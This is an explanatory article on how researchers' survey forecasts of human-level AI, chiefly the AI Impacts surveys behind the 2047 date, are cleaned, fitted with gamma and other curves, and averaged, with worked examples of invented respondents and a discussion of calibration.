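# Combining researchers' forecasts of human-level AI into one date

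## What the surveys ask and what an aggregate date is

Survey organisers ask AI researchers when machines will be able to do everything that human workers can, and usually publish the result as one year. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues estimated a 50% chance that unaided machines could outdo human workers at every task by 2047, if science continues undisrupted. The estimate comes from the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research organisation AI Impacts has run four times.

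AI Impacts computed the 2047 date from all the survey answers together, and could reasonably have made several choices in that computation differently. About half of the respondents gave the probability of human-level AI within 10, 20 and 40 years, without naming a year themselves. The rest said how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance. Adamczewski (2024) re-analysed the data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that this second group's median answer was 20 years, which points to 2043.

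### Who answers which questions

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues to take its surveys. In 2016 it invited those who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, and 352 responded (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). Further rounds took place in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round covered six venues and had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, from October 2025, describes the questions as almost entirely identical from round to round, so the organisers can compare answers across years.

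To keep the questionnaire short, the survey software shows each respondent a random subset of the questions. The question about human-level AI has two wordings. Most respondents see the one about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group sees the one about *full automation of labor* (FAOL), the point at which, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, AI Impacts had 1,714 usable answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL after cleaning.

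Both definitions exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and concern feasibility, not adoption. A date from this survey is therefore an estimate of when machines could do the work, and employers might take much longer to use them. Only the HLMI question includes the instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". People on the FAOL path first estimate when machines could take over four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then name an occupation they think will be among the last to be automated, and then answer the question about all occupations. The resulting dates are decades apart even though the two definitions look nearly equivalent, and this gap needs its own section.

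A second random draw, with equal odds, assigns each respondent to one of two answer formats. In the *fixed-years* format, respondents are given a number of years and estimate the probability that the milestone will be feasible within that time. In the *fixed-probabilities* format, they are given a probability and estimate the number of years. Respondents keep the same format for the whole survey to limit confusion. Each gives three numbers per milestone.

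| Wording | Fixed-years: the chance of reaching it within | The same horizons as calendar years, 2023 survey | Fixed-probabilities: the number of years until |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10, 20 and 40 years | 2033, 2043, 2063 | a 10%, 50% and 90% chance |
| FAOL | 10, 20 and 50 years | 2033, 2043, 2073 | a 10%, 50% and 90% chance |

The organisers introduced the 40 in the HLMI row by mistake in an earlier round and have kept it so that the rounds stay comparable. The paper on the 2016 survey gives yet another set of horizons, 10, 25 and 50 years, so anyone who re-runs the older data should take the horizons from the questionnaire, not the papers.

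### One person's answers as points on a curve

Behind either format lies the same object. Let T be the time, in years from the survey, at which the milestone becomes feasible. A person who is unsure about T can still say, for each year t, how likely it is that the milestone will have arrived by then:

F(t) = P(T ≤ t)

F is the *cumulative distribution function*, or CDF. It starts at or near zero and never falls, because a milestone reached by 2040 has also been reached by 2050. The *quantile* Q(p) inverts this, giving the first year at which F reaches p. The quantile at 50% is the *median*, the year by which the person thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived.

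Suppose a respondent named Ana answers the HLMI question in 2023 in the fixed-probabilities format, giving 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. Adamczewski found that these were the median answers to the three questions. Ana's curve passes through 10% in 2028, 50% in 2043 and 90% in 2073. The height of the curve in a given year is the probability she assigns to HLMI by then. The year when the curve reaches a given probability is her quantile for that probability, so her median is 2043. The 45 years between her 10% and 90% quantiles measure her own uncertainty, which is different from disagreement between respondents.

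In this notation, respondents give F(10), F(20) and F(40) in the fixed-years format, and Q(0.1), Q(0.5) and Q(0.9) in the fixed-probabilities format. Grace and colleagues noted in their 2017 paper that the formats sample different points on one curve and are otherwise logically equivalent. Respondents do not treat them as equivalent, and the literature that the 2017 paper drew on gave no clear guidance on which format yields more accurate forecasts, so the organisers use both.

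The headline date of 2047 is the median, or 50% quantile, of one curve that stands for the whole group. "Median" can also mean the answer of the person in the middle of a group, but 2047 is not a median in that sense. We therefore can't conclude from it that half of the researchers expect HLMI before 2047, or that the typical researcher would name that year.

### Four steps from answers to a date

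The calculation that ends in a year such as 2047 has four steps.

1. Clean the answers. Drop sets of three that no rising curve could pass through, and repair obvious slips of typing.
2. Fit a curve to each person's three points. AI Impacts uses a gamma distribution, a family of curves over positive times with two adjustable parameters, and picks the member with the smallest squared errors.
3. Combine the people. AI Impacts takes all the individual curves and averages their probabilities at each year.
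4. Combine the wordings. AI Impacts gives the two answer formats equal weight in one result but keeps HLMI and FAOL apart. Adamczewski merges those as well.

The date is then a quantile of the final curve. In the 2023 survey, the curve for HLMI reached 10% after 4 years (2027) and 50% after 24 years (2047). The analyst can also combine steps 3 and 4 by putting all the fitted curves into a single pool.

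Cleaning the answers requires judgement. The most common fault that makes an answer impossible is a set of probabilities that falls over time, such as 60% within 10 years and 40% within 20. Grace and colleagues removed 555 such sets in 2023. They also removed 117 sets in which the three probabilities added up to 100%, but only where the same person had given falling probabilities on another question, on the suspicion that these people were splitting 100% among three periods. Someone who writes 20%, 30% and 50% for 10, 20 and 40 years may mean exactly that, or may mean 20% in the first period, 30% in the next and 50% in the last, which would put the points on the curve at 20%, 50% and 100%. If the second person's answers are read literally, the curve is much too late. The rule catches only people who also gave falling probabilities on another question, so some misread answers probably remain,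 and each of them pushes the fixed-years results later.

Smaller exclusions removed 568 incomplete sets, 95 without a numeric year and 21 without a numeric probability. In total, the exclusions removed at most 1,356 of the 17,793 sets across all the survey's milestones, under 8%. The exact counts are slightly uncertain because the 2025 paper attributes the falling probabilities to 206 participants in one place and 196 in another. The preprint also gives 196, so that number may be left over from it.

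The organisers corrected other answers and kept them. When a question asked for a number of years and a respondent entered something between 2000 and 3000, the organisers treated it as a calendar year and subtracted the year of the survey, so 2033 became 10 in the 2023 survey. They replaced "never" and "infinity" with 100,000,000 years in 2023, and with the largest number any other respondent gave in 2022. They state that their 2023 analysis was not sensitive to the size of the replacement value.

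Data cleaning and code changes can slightly shift the aggregate date. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* put a 50% chance of HLMI 37 years away, in 2059. Using the same answers, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) restated the result as 2060 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the preprint of the 2025 paper, and attributed the difference to small code changes and better data cleaning.

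### Why the raw answers cannot give the date

Fitting a curve to each person's answers is the step that most needs defending, because respondents typed numbers into text boxes and never saw the curves that analysts later drew through them. Reporting only what people wrote would be more faithful, and Adamczewski grants that this may be preferable for anyone looking at a single question in a single format. But it causes problems when the aim is to combine everyone's answers into one date.

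A second invented respondent, Ben, answers in the fixed-years format. He gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40, which, like Ana's answers, are the middle answers in the real data. Ana's three numbers are years and Ben's are probabilities, so nobody can average them directly. When both sets of answers are plotted as probability against year, they share only one year, 2043, for which Ana gives 50% and Ben 30%, an average of 40%. For 2033 Ben gives 10%, but Ana's answers show only that her probability lies between the 10% she gave for 2028 and the 50% she gave for 2043. For 2063 Ben gives 50%, while Ana's probability is somewhere between 50% and 90%.

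The average of Ana's and Ben's probabilities therefore reaches 50% at some point after 2043 and no later than 2063. The raw answers aren't enough to narrow that twenty-year window. Getting a single year requires fitting a curve, which means deciding how Ana's probability rises between the points she gave. The same problem applies to the whole sample. A respondent in the fixed-years format gives a year for a 50% chance only if one of their three probabilities happens to be 50%, as Ben's last one is.

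Comparing survey rounds raises a related problem. Horizons in the fixed-years format count from the date of the survey, so the HLMI question covered 2032, 2042 and 2062 in the 2022 round and 2033, 2043 and 2063 in the 2023 round. No calendar year appears in both, and comparing the answers for "within 20 years" would mix changes of opinion with the passage of time. With curves, an analyst can compare both rounds at the same calendar year. Curves also make it possible to pool HLMI with FAOL in the fixed-years format, where the last horizon is 40 years for HLMI and 50 for FAOL.

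One way around this is to drop the half of the sample that was given fixed years and take the median answer to the question about a 50% chance. This needs no curve and gives 2043 for HLMI, but it discards half of the respondents, and the remaining half tends to give earlier dates. Another way appears in the main chart of the 2017 paper, where Grace and colleagues plotted a LOESS curve, a smooth regression line through all respondents' points at once, next to their average of individual curves. The LOESS curve does not require the analyst to choose a family of distributions. But it ignores which three points belong to one person, and it treats the years as given and the probabilities as the answers, which is backwards for everyone in the fixed-probabilities format. The 2017 paper took its reported dates from the average of individual curves.

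Ana's case also shows roughly how much the fitted curve adds. A straight line between her first two points would put her at about 23% in 2033. Other rising curves, equally consistent with her answers, could put her at 12% or 45%.

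## Fitting a curve to one respondent's answers

Ana gave no probability for 2033, so an analyst who wants one has to draw a curve through or near her three points. AI Impacts draws it from the gamma family, and has done so since the first survey. The CDF of a gamma distribution is

F(t; k, θ) = [1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ)] × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

where t is the number of years since the survey and Γ(k) is the constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. The analyst can adjust two numbers. The *scale*, θ, stretches the curve along the time axis, so doubling it doubles every quantile. The *shape*, k, sets the proportions between early and late quantiles. With a shape of 1, the chance that the milestone arrives next year, if it hasn't arrived yet, stays the same forever. With a larger shape that yearly chance starts near zero and grows, and with a smaller one it starts high and falls.

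The fitting runs as follows for each respondent.

1. Write the answers as three pairs (tᵢ, pᵢ) of years and probabilities. Ana's are (5, 0.1), (20, 0.5) and (50, 0.9), and Ben's are (10, 0.1), (20, 0.3) and (40, 0.5). From here on the answer format makes no difference.
2. Pick trial values of k and θ and compute F at the three times.
3. Subtract each result from the respondent's probability, square the differences and add them up: S(k, θ) = Σ [pᵢ − F(tᵢ; k, θ)]².
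4. Adjust k and θ until no further change lowers S.
5. Keep the resulting curve and use it in place of the answers.

S is the *loss function*, the measure of misfit, and this version is called least squares or squared error. It measures every miss as a difference in probability, even for people like Ana who answered in years. A computer can easily minimise it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which reports a 2019 survey of 296 machine-learning researchers, used *optim*, the general-purpose minimiser in the statistics language R.

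For Ana, a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 already fit closely. That curve gives probabilities of 10.1% at 5 years, 49.8% at 20 and 88.3% at 50, so S is about 0.0003. It reaches her three probabilities after 5.0, 20.1 and 53.1 years. The minimiser can find a slightly better fit with a shape near 1.6 and a scale near 15.4, where the probabilities are 9.5%, 50.6% and 89.7% and S falls below 0.0001. Her fitted median is 19.7 years, compared with the 20 she wrote. The curve also gives probabilities for years her answers don't cover, such as about 24% for 2033 and 82% for 2063.

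A gamma curve fits Ben's answers less well. The best fit has a shape near 1.3 and a scale near 39, and it gives 13%, 27% and 52% where he gave 10%, 30% and 50%. Its median is between 38 and 39 years, although he put 50% at 40. An error of three percentage points is small next to the disagreement between respondents, but fitting the curve has already changed his forecast.

### The missing reason for the gamma

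Grace and colleagues gave no reason in their 2017 paper for choosing the gamma family. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, and Zhang and colleagues also fitted gammas by least squares, citing Grace and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues do give a reason for using a continuous curve, though it would apply to any smooth family. If a forecaster gives an event a high probability of happening by 7 July and it happens on 14 July, a forecast for that single date scores badly even though it was nearly right, whereas a curve gives a probability for every date.

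Adamczewski found no justification for the gamma in any earlier analysis of the survey and knows of no strong argument for imposing a particular family. He allows that theory can sometimes justify one. If experts think of a quantity as the sum of many small independent contributions, an analyst might reasonably impose a normal distribution, even on answers that don't quite fit it. The gamma can similarly be interpreted as the total waiting time for k steps in a row, each taking a random length of time that averages θ years. Ana's curve would then describe 1.6 steps averaging about 15 years each. None of the papers on these surveys claims that researchers think human-level AI will arrive in that way.

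The family is convenient because it covers only positive times and has a long right tail, as the raw answers do. Its two parameters also make it easy to fit, but with only two, it fits less well when a respondent's answers are less evenly spaced than Ana's.

### Why two parameters cannot match three answers

A gamma distribution's scale multiplies every quantile by the same factor, so only its shape affects the ratios between quantiles. The 10% and 50% years determine both parameters, and therefore the 90% year. The gamma curves below all have a median of 20 years.

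| Shape | Scale (years) | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.9 | 0.7 | 20 | 119 |
| 1 | 28.9 | 3.0 | 20 | 66 |
| 1.5 | 16.9 | 4.9 | 20 | 53 |
| 2 | 11.9 | 6.3 | 20 | 46 |
| 4.5 | 4.8 | 10.0 | 20 | 35 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 12.9 | 20 | 29 |

Ana's 5, 20 and 50 lie close to the row for shape 1.5. A third invented respondent, Carl, says 5 years for a 10% chance, 10 years for 50% and 100 years for 90%. He coherently believes that HLMI will probably come soon, but that it could take a very long time if the current approach fails. Doubling his answers to compare them with the table gives 10, 20 and 200. The gamma that goes through 10 and 20 reaches 90% at 35, which is about 18 years on Carl's own timescale, compared with the 100 he gave.

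A gamma with a fatter tail would miss the first two answers. For instance, one with a shape of 1 and a scale of 20 gives 22%, 39% and 99% at 5, 10 and 100 years, and its S is 0.035. The curve that matches the answers at 5 and 10 years exactly has an S of only 0.010, all from the third point, so it is the least-squares fit. It gives a chance of less than one in ten trillion that HLMI has not arrived by year 100, whereas Carl gave a chance of one in ten.

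### Squared error and log loss

Carl's third answer counts for little because of the loss function. Probabilities stop at 100%, so the fitted curve can exceed a 90% answer by at most ten percentage points, which adds a squared error of 0.01 however absurd the tail becomes. The same limit applies to a curve that falls to zero at the 10% point. At the 50% point the squared error can reach 0.25, so minimising the total error keeps the curve close to the middle answer and lets it miss one of the outer ones.

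Adamczewski saw this pattern in the 2023 data. He ranked the gamma fits for the fixed-probabilities format from best to worst and plotted nine examples from the worse half. The median fit was acceptable. Among the examples from about the 84th to the 95th percentile, some curves went exactly through two points and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance of reaching a milestone within 150 years, and the fitted gamma gave 99.98%. The gap is ten percentage points, but it raises the odds from 9 to 1 to roughly 7,000 to 1, a 777-fold change. Another fit was off by a factor of 13 at the 10% point. He estimates that squared error produces extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data.

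His remedy is a different loss function, the *log loss* or cross-entropy:

L(k, θ) = −Σ [pᵢ ln F(tᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − F(tᵢ))]

With log loss, the penalty grows without limit as the fitted probability approaches 0 or 100% at a point where the respondent gave neither answer. Adamczewski motivates this penalty by treating each answer as a distribution over two outcomes, arrived or not arrived, and measuring how far the fitted distribution is from it (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). He presents this only as an analogy, because the three answers are points on a single curve, not separate forecasts. Log loss eliminates the extremely large odds ratios. For most respondents, the two loss functions give nearly the same curve.

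No gamma curve fits all of Carl's answers, so switching from least squares to log loss improves the fit to his tail but worsens the fit to his median. A perfect match to his answers would have a log loss of 1.34. The sharp curve that least squares selects scores about 4.1, and the best gamma under log loss, with a shape near 0.65 and a scale near 55, scores about 1.45. The log-loss curve gives roughly 23%, 34% and 92% at his three years. Its tail is about right, but its median is about 20 years, compared with the 10 he stated. Least squares is therefore better for someone interested only in median dates, and log loss is better for someone interested in the chance of a long wait.

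### Curves that pass through every point

Adamczewski's minimum standard is that a respondent's curve should go through the three points the respondent gave. Using a distribution with three parameters doesn't guarantee this. After extensive trials, he concluded that one such distribution, the generalised gamma, can't match three arbitrary points, though he has no proof. He knows of no standard three-parameter family that can.

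He therefore used what he calls *flexible distributions*, which are based on interpolation, a way of drawing smooth curves through given points. They match three or more points exactly, keep a simple shape in between, and can have a lower or upper bound. Because the fit is exact, no loss function is needed. However, the algorithm is proprietary. Adamczewski has published his code and the fitted curves for the survey, so others can reproduce his aggregates, but someone with new data would need his paid service or another method.

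Replacing the gamma with these curves or with the Weibull, a common two-parameter family for waiting times, barely changed the aggregate. Switching to log loss also made little difference. This is surprising because some of the individual fits are so bad, and Adamczewski says he doesn't fully understand it. His main explanation is that most fits were acceptable. The errors also go in both directions. Carl's curve is too high at 100 years, while the curve of someone whose 10% answer is unusually early will be too low in the first few years. Averaging many people's probabilities cancels some of these errors.

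### Beyond the last year asked

Matching a respondent's three answers exactly does not show that the curve is right beyond the last one. This hardly matters for Ana, whose answers went up to 90%, but it can matter a great deal for people in the fixed-years format. In the 2023 survey, their median answers on full automation of labor were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. A person who gave exactly those answers described the curve only up to 10%, and the formula supplies the rest.

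The table shows one curve from each of three two-parameter families. Each curve passes exactly through the respondent's answers of 2% at 20 years and 10% at 50 years, and is within 0.6 percentage points of the 0% answer at 10 years. A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm is normally distributed.

| Family | Chance by 30 years | Chance by 100 years | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
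| Weibull | 4.1% | 31% | 142 | 277 |
| Gamma | 4.2% | 29% | 159 | 370 |
| Lognormal | 4.3% | 24% | 229 | about 1,050 |

For a survey taken in 2023, this person's median is 2165, 2182 or 2252 depending on the family of curves, and the three answers give no reason to prefer one of those years over the others. Individual medians from such fits therefore mostly reflect the formula.

The columns for 30 and 100 years show most of the reason the family matters so much for one person and so little for the aggregate. AI Impacts averages probabilities at each year, and at 30 years the three curves differ by about a fifth of a percentage point. Whether this person's median is 142 or 229 years away therefore has practically no influence on an aggregate date in the 2040s. The published 50% date for HLMI, 24 years after the survey, falls within the horizons that every fixed-years respondent was asked about,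 so it depends almost entirely on interpolation.

The choice of curve can matter more for later dates. The published 50% date for FAOL is 2116, 93 years after the survey and well past the 50-year horizon. If half of a sample were people like the one in the table, switching them all from Weibull to lognormal would lower the average probability at 100 years by about three percentage points. The aggregate curve is nearly flat by then, so three points could correspond to a difference of many years. The same caution applies to any high quantile, such as an 80% date. It also applies to any method that takes the mean or median of individual dates, because those methods use the right-hand columns of the table directly.

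Adamczewski's finding is therefore good evidence about the aggregates he computed but weak evidence about other summaries of the same fits. Anyone producing an aggregate can easily check whether the choice of curve family matters by refitting with a second family and comparing the dates they plan to publish, instead of comparing the curves by eye.

### Answers that no gamma can represent

Some respondents' three answers have no best-fitting gamma curve. The most common case is 0% at every horizon. A gamma curve is above zero at every time after the survey, so the minimiser can always lower S by pushing the curve further into the future, and it stops only when the improvement drops below its tolerance. The resulting median is meaningless, since it might be several centuries or many millennia away depending on the starting values. On the FAOL question in 2023, the 15th-percentile answer for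 50 years was 0%, so at least about 15% of the fixed-years respondents gave zero there. Any of them whose answers never fell as the horizon lengthened must also have given zero at 10 and 20 years. In the aggregate, these respondents count as zeros over any period for which the curve is likely to be read.

Answers of 100% at every horizon cause the opposite problem, because the minimiser compresses the curve towards the survey date. For some individual occupations, such as retail salesperson, at least a quarter of respondents gave 100% for the last horizon.

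A more basic problem is that every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, while a respondent may well believe that the milestone might never happen. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that it partly explains why their aggregate curve, built from the median shape and median scale, rises so steeply. They also warn readers about the far end of that curve.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues replaced a written "never" with 100,000,000 years, but another very large number would have done as well. Suppose someone answers 20 years for 10%, 50 years for 50% and "never" for 90%. The fitted gamma curve passes through the first two points and reaches 100% long before the third, which adds a penalty of 0.01 whether "never" is entered as ten thousand years or ten billion. The curve reaches 90% after about a century, so the replacement keeps this respondent in the sample but loses their answer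 that the probability would never get that high.

Few people answer "never", or give a number that amounts to it, when asked for a number of years. The mean of the raw answers for a 90% chance of FAOL was about 1.01 million years, so even if that came entirely from entries of 100,000,000, they were at most about 1% of the answers. This doesn't show that only 1% of researchers doubt that FAOL will happen, because a text box that asks for a number of years discourages people from answering "never".

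In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 members of the US public when AI systems with subjective experience would exist and, separately, how likely it was that they never would. The researchers' median answer for "never" was 10% and their mean was 29%. Dreksler and colleagues add that their fixed-probabilities format had no option for "never", which may have made those forecasts too early. If a respondent gives a probability q for "never", an analyst can divide the probabilities in their forecast by (1 − q), fit an ordinary curve to the results, and multiply that curve by (1 − q), so that it levels off at 1 − q instead of 100%.

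Their survey also contains a kind of answer that never comes up for HLMI, a nonzero probability that the event has already happened. One of the dates in the fixed-years version was 2024, the year of the survey, and the researchers' mean probability that AI systems already had subjective experience was 12%. A gamma distribution that starts at the survey date has a cumulative probability of zero on that date, so it can't fit a nonzero answer.

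Like AI Impacts, Zhang and colleagues dropped out-of-order answers, which removed 12 people. They also excluded two people whose text they couldn't interpret as a number. Dreksler and colleagues excluded out-of-order forecasts, sets with fewer than three valid answers, and any year of 9999 or later. The last rule removes extreme sceptics, whom AI Impacts keeps by giving them a very large number. Removing them can only make the group's forecast look earlier than it is.

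### A sequence of fits with a test at each step

Dreksler and colleagues preregistered a plan to fit gamma distributions but abandoned it, explaining that two parameters usually can't encode a respondent's three data points and that earlier studies using the gamma had therefore not fully captured what people said. They instead used four families of distributions in sequence, moving to the next only when a fit failed a test.

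They began with the *metalog*, a family that its inventor defined through the quantiles instead of the CDF. In a version with three coefficients and a lower bound of zero, the year t at which the curve reaches probability p satisfies

ln t = a + b L + c (p − 0.5) L, with L = ln(p / (1 − p))

Three answers give three linear equations for a, b and c, so no search is necessary. For Carl, the solution is a = 2.30, b = 0.68 and c = 0.92, and the curve goes exactly through 5, 10 and 100 years. If c is more than about 1.67 times b, the formula no longer describes a rising curve, as would happen if Carl's middle answer were 6 years instead of 10. The formula also fails for answers of exactly 0% or 100%, because L is then infinite.

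When the metalog failed for a respondent in the fixed-probabilities format, the first fallback was the Johnson quantile-parameterised distribution, another family defined by its quantiles. The second was a mixture of three skew-normal curves (bell curves that can lean to one side), fitted by least squares on the probabilities. The third was a lognormal with an adjustable starting point, fitted by least squares on the years.

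Each fit had to match all three answers to within 0.01 in probability for the mixture and to within one year for the other three families. The results below are for researchers and the public together.

| Outcome | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Metalog | 812 | 66.4% |
| Johnson distribution | 18 | 1.5% |
| Skew-normal mixture | 90 | 7.4% |
| Shifted lognormal | 194 | 15.9% |
| No acceptable fit, excluded | 109 | 8.9% |

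The test is the best part of this procedure because it counts the respondents whose answers the gamma curve fits badly. A least-squares fit always returns a curve, however bad, so without the test a reader of the aggregate couldn't tell how many respondents it misrepresents. But excluding those respondents makes the result depend on who they were. If most of the 109 gave 0% throughout, the aggregate without them is too early.

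The mixture is somewhat suspect because it has twelve parameters for three data points. Many different mixtures fit those points equally well, and the one the computer finds depends on where its search starts. Even two well-behaved families that match every answer can disagree outside the range of those answers. The metalog through Carl's three points reaches 99% after about 1,800 years, while a shifted lognormal through the same points does so after about 1,010 and assigns zero probability to the first 4.7 years.

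## Averaging the curves year by year

AI Impacts combines the fitted curves by averaging their probabilities at each year. For n respondents with curves F₁ to Fₙ, the group's probability t years after the survey is

F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

This is the *mean of CDFs*, which statisticians call the linear opinion pool. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) describes it as the most common way to merge forecasts given as whole distributions.

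The averaged curve is also called a mixture. It is the distribution of the date obtained by picking a respondent at random and then drawing a date at random from that person's curve. Each respondent is picked with probability 1/n, and if respondent i is picked, the date falls within t years with probability Fᵢ(t). Summing over all respondents gives F₁(t)/n + … + Fₙ(t)/n, which is F̄(t). An analyst can also estimate the median of the averaged curve by drawing 1,000 dates from each fitted curve, sorting them all together and taking the middle one.

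### Three respondents with very different curves

Dan, Eva and Finn are three more invented respondents. Each has an exponential curve, which is a gamma with a shape of 1, so its median m determines the whole curve: F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m). Dan's median is 10 years, Eva's is 30 and Finn's is 200.

| | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 1.5 | 10 | 33 |
| Eva | 4.6 | 30 | 100 |
| Finn | 30 | 200 | 664 |
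| Average of the three curves | 3.4 | 31 | 348 |

The dates in the last row have no simple formula, so a computer has to search for the year in which the three probabilities add up to 30%, 150% or 270%. At 3.4 years Dan gives 21.2%, Eva 7.6% and Finn 1.2%, so Dan supplies about 70% of the total. At 31 years they give 88.5%, 51.3% and 10.2%. At 348 years Dan's and Eva's probabilities are both practically 100%, so the average reaches 90% only when Finn's reaches 70%.

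Changing one person's forecast at a time shows how much each of them matters at each end.

| Change to the panel | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 31 | 348 |
| Dan's median falls from 10 to 5 years | 2.0 | 25 | 348 |
| Finn's median rises from 200 to 400 years | 3.5 | 34 | 695 |
| Finn says "never" | 3.6 | 37 | none |

The 10% date depends mainly on the people with the shortest forecasts, and the 90% date depends almost entirely on those with the longest. If Dan moved his forecast earlier, for example, the 90% date would not change.

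In the last row the averaged curve levels off at two thirds, because a third of the panel contributes zero in every year. If a share s of respondents give the milestone practically no chance over some period, the average can't rise above 1 − s during that period. If s is 15%, the average reaches 50% only when everyone else averages 59%, and it can't reach 90%. This helps to explain why the published 80% date for FAOL in the 2023 survey is 2843. Adamczewski found that even for 2500, when most of the fitted curves make FAOL nearly certain, a sizeable minority of low curves keeps the average far lower. Some of those low curves are arbitrary fits to answers of 0% at every horizon, so a date like 2843 is partly an artifact of the curve fitting.

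The year in which the averaged curve reaches a given probability must lie between the earliest and latest individual years for that probability. Before the earliest individual 10% year, for example, everyone is below 10%, so the average is too, and after the latest one everyone is above it. The same holds for subgroups, because the whole sample's curve is the average of its subgroups' curves weighted by size. In the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues put the 50% date for HLMI 30 years away among respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia, 74 years away among those who had been undergraduates in North America, and 45 years away for the whole sample. A different mix of regions would have moved the date for the whole sample, even if forecasts within each region had stayed the same.

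### The mean and the variance

If respondent i's curve has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², the two-stage lottery gives the mean and variance of the averaged curve:

mean = average of the μᵢ = μ̄

variance = average of the σᵢ² + average of the (μᵢ − μ̄)²

The mean follows directly. For the variance, the difference between a drawn date and μ̄ is the difference between the date and its own curve's mean plus the difference between that mean and μ̄. When this sum is squared and averaged, the cross term vanishes, because the dates drawn from a curve average to that curve's mean. The variance is the sum of the two remaining terms, which measure the respondents' own uncertainty and their disagreement with each other.

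An exponential curve's mean is its median divided by 0.693, and its variance is the square of its mean. The means for Dan, Eva and Finn are 14, 43 and 289 years, so the averaged curve has a mean of 115 years. The three curves' variances average 28,445, and the disagreement between their means adds 15,125, about a third of the total variance of 43,570. The averaged curve's standard deviation is therefore 209 years.

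The mean of the averaged curve is nearly four times its 50% year, entirely because of Finn's curve. In the real survey the mean would be useless, since a handful of curves fitted to answers of 0% could put it almost anywhere. The variance formula is more informative. It shows that averaging more respondents' curves doesn't narrow the result, whereas averaging more independent measurements of a length gives an increasingly precise estimate. With ten thousand people like Dan, Eva and Finn, in equal numbers, the averaged curve would be exactly the same.

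The second term reflects differences in question wording as well as differences of opinion. Adamczewski suggests that a purist might call expert opinion unstable or undefined instead of saying that experts disagree. The averaged curve includes that instability as though it were uncertainty about AI.

### What happens to calibration

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events they give a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The average of several calibrated forecasts is not itself calibrated.

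Suppose two forecasters judge many yes-or-no questions, half of which turn out yes. Each has a private clue that points the right way 80% of the time, and the two clues go wrong independently. Each forecaster says 80% when their clue points to yes and 20% when it points to no, so both are calibrated. When both clues point to yes, the average forecast is 80%, but those questions turn out yes 94% of the time, since 0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94. The average is too low because it doesn't account for the extra evidence from two independent clues agreeing.

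Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that this happens with any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts that puts weight on at least two of them. The average is uncalibrated and not sharp enough. According to *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017), it is *underconfident*, meaning that in expectation it lies too close to the base rate, which is 50% in the example.

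Gneiting and Ranjan extended the result to whole curves in their 2011 paper. Their proof uses the height of each forecaster's curve at the date the event actually happened. Over many forecasts, a calibrated forecaster's heights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12. If the curves are too wide, the heights bunch in the middle and the variance is lower. The height of the averaged curve is the average of the individual heights, and an average can't vary more than its most variable component. For calibrated forecasters, the variance of the averaged curve's height is therefore below 1/12 unless their heights always coincide, which means the averaged curve is too wide. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies this result to forecasts of waiting times, and researchers' AI timelines are forecasts of this kind.

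The averaged curve's excess width depends on how much the researchers disagree. Its variance is the average individual variance plus the disagreement term. The squared error of its mean is the average individual squared error minus the same term, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If each person's variance matches their squared error over many forecasts, the averaged curve's variance exceeds the squared error of its mean by twice the disagreement term, on average. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that the factor of two holds for a family of scoring rules.

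All of this assumes that each forecaster is calibrated. If the two forecasters with 80% clues are overconfident and say 94% and 6%, their average is 94% when both clues point to yes and 50% when they conflict, which is exactly right in both cases. If they are even more overconfident and say 99% and 1%, the average is still too extreme whenever they agree. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), Hora showed in 2004 that linear pooling can improve calibration when individuals are overconfident, and later work found that the pool can stay overconfident when overconfident experts differ little. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014) adds that the pool tends towards underconfidence as the individuals' means spread further apart.

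It is hard to say which case applies to AI researchers. In the 2023 data, the middle 70% of their answers for a 50% chance of HLMI ran from 7 to 50 years, and disagreement that large suggests on its own that the averaged curve is too wide. But the theorem about calibrated forecasters can't apply directly, because at least some of the disagreement is error. Researchers were randomly assigned to one of two answer formats, so the two groups should have had the same information on average, but they gave different dates. At least one group is therefore not calibrated. Individuals may also be overconfident, which is common but hasn't been established for these forecasts. If they are, the extra width could be too much, too little or about right.

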